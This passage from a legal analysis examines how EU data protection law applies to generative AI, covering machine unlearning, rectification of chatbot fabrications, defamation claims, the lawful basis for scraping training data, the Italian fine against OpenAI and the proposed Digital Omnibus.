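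Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify that approximate unlearning has worked. The model's performance can also fall sharply as a developer removes more data. In some studies, attackers who could query a model before and after unlearning used the difference to reconstruct the deleted data, so asking for erasure could leave someone more exposed.

Scale is another difficulty. Binns and Edwards extrapolated from a 2024 test and expected performance to degrade significantly if requests reached the hundreds of thousands. Google processed about three million requests to remove search results in the first five years of the right to be forgotten. The comparison is rough because the test measured the removal of documents, and one person may appear in many documents or share a document with hundreds of others. Binns and Edwards think unlearning would suit people who have enough material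 online for a model to have absorbed it, but not so much that removing it becomes impractical.

The CNIL considers retraining on corrected data the most effective remedy. A developer can collect requests, handle them together in the next training run, and use filters until then. But retraining is extremely expensive, and it does not change copies that people have already downloaded. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and Grasshoff and colleagues think it nearly impossible to inform everyone who holds a copy of such a model. Article 17(2) requires a controller that has made data public to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure request, but the GDPR has no equivalent duty for rectification.

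Both methods have a more fundamental weakness against fabrications, because they remove the influence of training data and a fabrication may not come from any particular data. Deleting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as Hanff demanded of OpenAI, would have stopped those models from repeating the error, but a replacement trained without his data might have made it too. Deletion makes more sense as a response to unlawful training than to fabrication.

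### Does technical impossibility excuse the developer?

noyb's answer is no. Its lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli argues that AI companies cannot hide false information from users while they continue to process it internally, because the GDPR covers internal data as much as data that a company shares. This is persuasive if the model really contains the false statement. It is weaker for a fabrication that the model generates afresh each time, since there may be nothing false to process until the answer appears.

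The wording of the law gives noyb better support. The accuracy principle requires "every reasonable step", but the right to rectification in Article 16 has no such qualification. Article 19, which requires controllers to tell recipients about corrections, makes an exception where this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The legislators evidently knew how to write such an exception and did not put one in Article 16. Juliussen and colleagues, whom Grasshoff and colleagues cite, even argue that Article 17 gives people a legal basis to demand full retraining.

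Barczentewicz takes the opposing view, arguing for proportionate steps. Recital 4 supports this view because it says the law must balance data protection against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The CNIL accordingly considers cost and feasibility. In one of its examples, a public figure requests erasure from a language model that correctly describes public figures' roles, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. Binns and Edwards similarly suggest that, where developers cannot fully satisfy every request, a proportionality test could rank requests by the severity of the violation or the harm.

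Proportionality is the more workable approach, but it gives developers less protection than they might hope. The public figure in the CNIL's example wanted to remove accurate information, which has value to other people. Nobody has a comparable interest in a false report that a privacy consultant has died. The CNIL also warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests that they can now refuse. And a developer that cannot rewrite its model can still test the prompts that a complainant supplies, add retrieval, or make the chatbot decline the question. OpenAI may have been right that it could not change the text about Olejnik, but that did not show that blocking his name was the best alternative.

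Grasshoff and colleagues note that a developer might also rely on Articles 11 and 12(2), which let a controller refuse a request if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person in its data. They fear that a broad reading of these articles would create a dangerous loophole, since the CNIL accepts that developers often cannot identify a person in a model. The articles should not help a developer much against a complaint like Holmen's, where the user typed a full name and the chatbot answered with his home town.

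Olejnik's complaint focuses on the design stage. He accepts that a tool for removing data from a trained model might not exist yet, but asks whether anyone is working on one. Under Article 25(1), controllers must consider the state of the art and the cost of implementation, so they are not required to do the impossible. But the article makes it harder for a company to build a system that cannot be corrected and then use that as a defence.

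### Would defamation law work better?

Binns and Edwards consider libel a possible but not ideal remedy for someone whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime. The rules differ widely between countries, it is unclear whether a developer counts as the publisher of a model's output, and a successful claimant may get modest damages when the real aim is to stop the chatbot from repeating the falsehood. A clickbait website once published an apparently AI-generated quotation attributed to Binns and wrongly placed him at Cambridge instead of Oxford. Suing the website would not stop a model from inventing another quotation.

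Such a claim failed in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a court in the US state of Georgia decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had told the journalist Frederick Riehl that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. According to the media law blog Inforrm, the court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not prove any recoverable damages. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and concluded that the story was false before acting on it. A claim in England might also struggle on these facts, because the claimant must show serious harm to reputation.

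Under the GDPR, Walters could have asked for a correction without showing that anyone believed the accusation. This difference from defamation law matters even more for Hanff, because a statement is defamatory only if it tends to damage someone's reputation, and a false report that someone has died usually does not.

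## Is there a lawful basis for training on scraped personal data?

Hanff said that OpenAI acted unlawfully if it trawled the internet for its training data. EU regulators, by contrast, accept that a company can sometimes lawfully scrape personal data to train a model, but they set demanding conditions. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, takes the view in *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (2025) that the vast majority of generative models do not meet the GDPR's requirement of lawfulness.

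### Why developers don't ask for consent

Consent under the GDPR must be specific, informed and given before the processing starts. A developer that scrapes millions of websites has no contact with the people named on them and often can't work out who they are. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft the board adopted on 7 July for public consultation, therefore treat consent as most probably unavailable. Posting personal details on an open page does not count as consent to scraping, and neither does the absence of a robots.txt file, which website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away.

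Most of the other grounds in Article 6 are no more suitable. The developer has no contract with someone who merely appears on a web page, no law requires a company to build a chatbot, and training one isn't necessary to protect anyone's life. A developer that relies on the remaining ground, legitimate interests, must also respect people's right under Article 21 to object to the processing for reasons relating to their own situation. If someone objects, the developer has to stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

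### Applying the three-part test to one web page

Suppose a developer scrapes a village choir's website. One page thanks Y, a retired nurse, for organising the summer concert. The page, which Y did not write, also mentions that Y missed some rehearsals because of cancer treatment.

The developer must first identify a legitimate interest, which is easy to do. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example. A developer that doesn't yet know how people will use its model can instead describe the aim of the development, including whether it is commercial or scientific.

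The processing must also be necessary for that interest, so the EDPB asks whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. The developer's case is weaker here, because a model can learn from the choir's page how people write about concerts even if the developer replaces Y's name with a placeholder. The developer could fairly reply that software can't perfectly separate private people from public figures across billions of pages, and that a chatbot trained without names would be far less useful. The EDPB accepts training on large volumes of data and does not require developers to remove all names, but it says that narrower collection criteria "may be crucial" to passing the necessity test.

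Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against Y's interests and rights. The EDPB considers how private the data are, how much the developer collects, what could happen to the person as a result, and what that person could reasonably expect. People are more likely to expect reuse of information they made public themselves, but Y may not know that the choir's page exists.

The site's own rules also affect what people can reasonably expect. In one of the EDPB's examples, a platform is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and warns its users that it may happen, so they can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape their posts. In another, users cannot reasonably expect this, because the platform blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data. This makes Hanff's point about website terms somewhat relevant to the GDPR, because Y has less reason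 to expect scraping if Y knows that the choir forbids it.

If the balance favours the people whose data is scraped, the developer can try to change it with safeguards beyond those the law already requires, such as an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins. In the EDPB's most favourable example, a developer uses only freely accessible pages whose content the people concerned have clearly made public. The developer also respects copyright, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. The board says such a developer would generally pass the balancing test.

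The choir's page falls outside that example because Y did not publish it. Much of the web's information about private people, including news reports and other people's posts, falls outside it for the same reason. A developer that took the page with no safeguards would probably fail the test, but one that removed private names where it could and honoured objections would have a reasonable case.

### Health data and other special categories

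Article 9 also applies to the information about Y's cancer treatment. It prohibits processing special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the choir published this information, not Y.

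The category of sensitive data may also be wider than it looks. Korff (2024), an emeritus professor of international law, discusses EDPB guidance under which the test is whether someone could objectively infer sensitive information from the data, whatever the controller intends. For example, a page listing the members of a patients' group might reveal an illness without mentioning it. Korff argues that the guidance is not clear enough, including for scraped training data.

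Read strictly, Article 9 would make almost any large crawl of the web partly unlawful. The EDPB tries to avoid this result by relying on *GC and Others* (2019), a case about search engines. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a result. The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can cover a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally, if its activity sufficiently resembles a search engine's and it could not readily have identified the data in advance. The developer must filter what it collects, delete sensitive data it finds, make the model resistant to extraction and monitor the output. If Y complained, the developer would have to delete the sentence about cancer from its dataset.

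National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that a search engine can remove a result for one person, whereas a developer can't remove one person's data from a trained model and can only filter the output. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because the original page stays online after a search engine removes the result, so both remedies hide information without destroying it. The more important difference is that output filtering is less reliable, since a search engine can block a known link but a model can express the same fact in many different ways.

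### Do the guidelines ask too much?

More broadly, the article argues that the EDPB admits three limits on what developers and regulators can do, then imposes duties that take too little account of them. A developer that crawls the web without collection criteria may not know what personal data it holds, yet the EDPB wants precise criteria and filters before collection. This criticism is not entirely fair, because the EDPB could mean that developers should stop crawling without criteria, and its remarks on necessity support this reading.

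The article is more convincing about safeguards. It argues that because developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, output filters only hide the data and should not count as reducing the intrusion. A filter would still prevent one serious harm to Y, a neighbour learning about the cancer from a chatbot. But if the model contains that information, the developer would still have something Y never wanted it to have. If regulators accept filters too readily, they will end up assessing the developer's effort instead of the intrusion on Y's privacy.

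The EDPB also included respect for copyright in its favourable example, although civil courts normally decide whether someone has infringed private rights, and data protection authorities may lack the evidence to do so. The article concludes that the guidelines in effect require documented diligence. According to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean*, the consultation ran until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

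### What regulators have done so far

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for many of the large AI companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025, which is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies discuss a product with the Commission before launch, giving it a chance to influence the design. The Commission reported a significant increase in this work, partly because of generative AI. According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan said in May 2026 that AI accounted for 25% of the Commission's engagement with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that share.

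The Commission grouped its observations on AI under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, with no separate heading for accuracy. Early supervision may well prevent some unlawful training, but it does little for someone like Hanff, who discovers a false statement after the product is in use.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, chose to impose a fine. On 20 December 2024 it announced a €15 million penalty against OpenAI, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first generative AI fine under the GDPR. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge, listed the grounds in its judgment:

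- OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it began.
- Its privacy policy did not meet the transparency rules.
- It had no system to verify users' ages.
- It did not notify the Garante of a data breach in March 2023.
- It did not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier.

The first ground is closest to Hanff's claim, though narrower. The Garante faulted OpenAI for not identifying a lawful basis in advance, but did not find that no basis could exist. False statements about people were not among the grounds.

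The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026. The Irish regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened proceedings. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by that date. The court disagreed, partly because a 2019 EDPB opinion said that questions about a change of establishment "mainly" concern continuing breaches, wording that did not exclude completed ones.

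The court annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI without examining whether the company had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. This left open whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training the models behind ChatGPT. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called the decision the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe. *Establish, Then Escape* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around product launches. That concern seems justified, because a company could launch across Europe, set up a subsidiary during the investigation and have the case start again elsewhere.

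### When does unlawful training affect later use?

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB considered three scenarios in which a developer has trained a model unlawfully.

If the model still contains personal data and the same company later uses it, regulators must decide case by case how far the original breach affects that use. They look at whether training and use have separate purposes. If the company relies on legitimate interests for the later use, the unlawful training also counts in the balancing test. This scenario would apply to OpenAI and ChatGPT if Hanff is right about the training. The EDPB noted that regulators can order a company to erase the training data or even the model, if that is proportionate. Hanff's demand that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was therefore extreme, but within the range of possible remedies.

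A company that deploys another developer's model must itself make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model lawfully, for example by checking where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. Evans and Nance (2024) drew attention to this duty in *Data protection and training AI models*. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not consider European organisations' continued use of foundation models inherently unlawful, even though it believed that developers had obtained some sensitive data unlawfully.

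If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and a breach during training does not make that operation unlawful. Few large language models are likely to qualify. Even for those that do, the GDPR covers any personal data the company processes when people use the chatbot.

### Why lawful training doesn't settle the matter

The last scenario also shows why training and output need separate assessments. The EDPB says in its scraping guidelines that developers should consider accuracy in the final result of training as well as in collection, and minimise the risk of incorrect output. It adds that a model they expect to produce personal data should comply with the accuracy principle.

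Its practical advice, however, mostly concerns the training data. It recommends that developers scrape official or well-maintained sources, record the date of collection and check samples for factual accuracy before training. These steps should reduce errors that a model copies from bad or outdated pages, but they do much less to prevent fabrications. Even if the developer had a lawful basis for using the choir's page and everything on it was true, the model could still generate a statement that Y died of cancer, because death often follows cancer in the stories it was trained on. The lawful basis for training would not entitle the developer to refuse Y's request for a correction.

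### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, the Commission argues that simpler rules would reduce compliance costs, saving €5 billion by 2029. The Commission also says the proposal would maintain a high level of protection.

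The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Its text includes a new Article 88bis, under which companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that developers already often rely on this ground, so Article 88bis would confirm a practice whose legality is disputed. Special categories of personal data could remain in training data only incidentally and in residual amounts. Developers would have to delete any such data they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

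In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the article would make AI processing automatically lawful, even for information people entered decades ago, and that the largest US companies would gain most because they hold the most data. It also dismisses the Council's safeguards as references to existing duties.

KIberblick reads the article differently, arguing that the balancing test would still apply because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). That seems the better reading of the wording it describes, and Y could still argue that Y's interests outweigh the developer's. But noyb is largely right about the safeguards. The Council would let people object to AI processing whatever its legal basis, but they already have that right when a company uses their data under legitimate interests. And a law that names AI training as a use of legitimate interests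 would probably make regulators and courts more reluctant to find against a developer.

Korff's main concern is the definition of personal data, which the Commission proposed to narrow and the Council left unchanged. In a paper for Lawgent in October 2026, Korff welcomed the withdrawal of the change but warned that attempts to revive it continue, and that adopting it would fundamentally undermine data protection and violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. KIberblick finds part of the Commission's idea in the Council's new Article 25a, under which coded data are not personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone from them. This resembles the Court's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*. The article could make it easier for developers to buy coded datasets, but it would not help them with a chatbot's answer that gives Y's full name.

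The Omnibus's data protection changes are not yet law. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's objections went beyond privacy and included the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.
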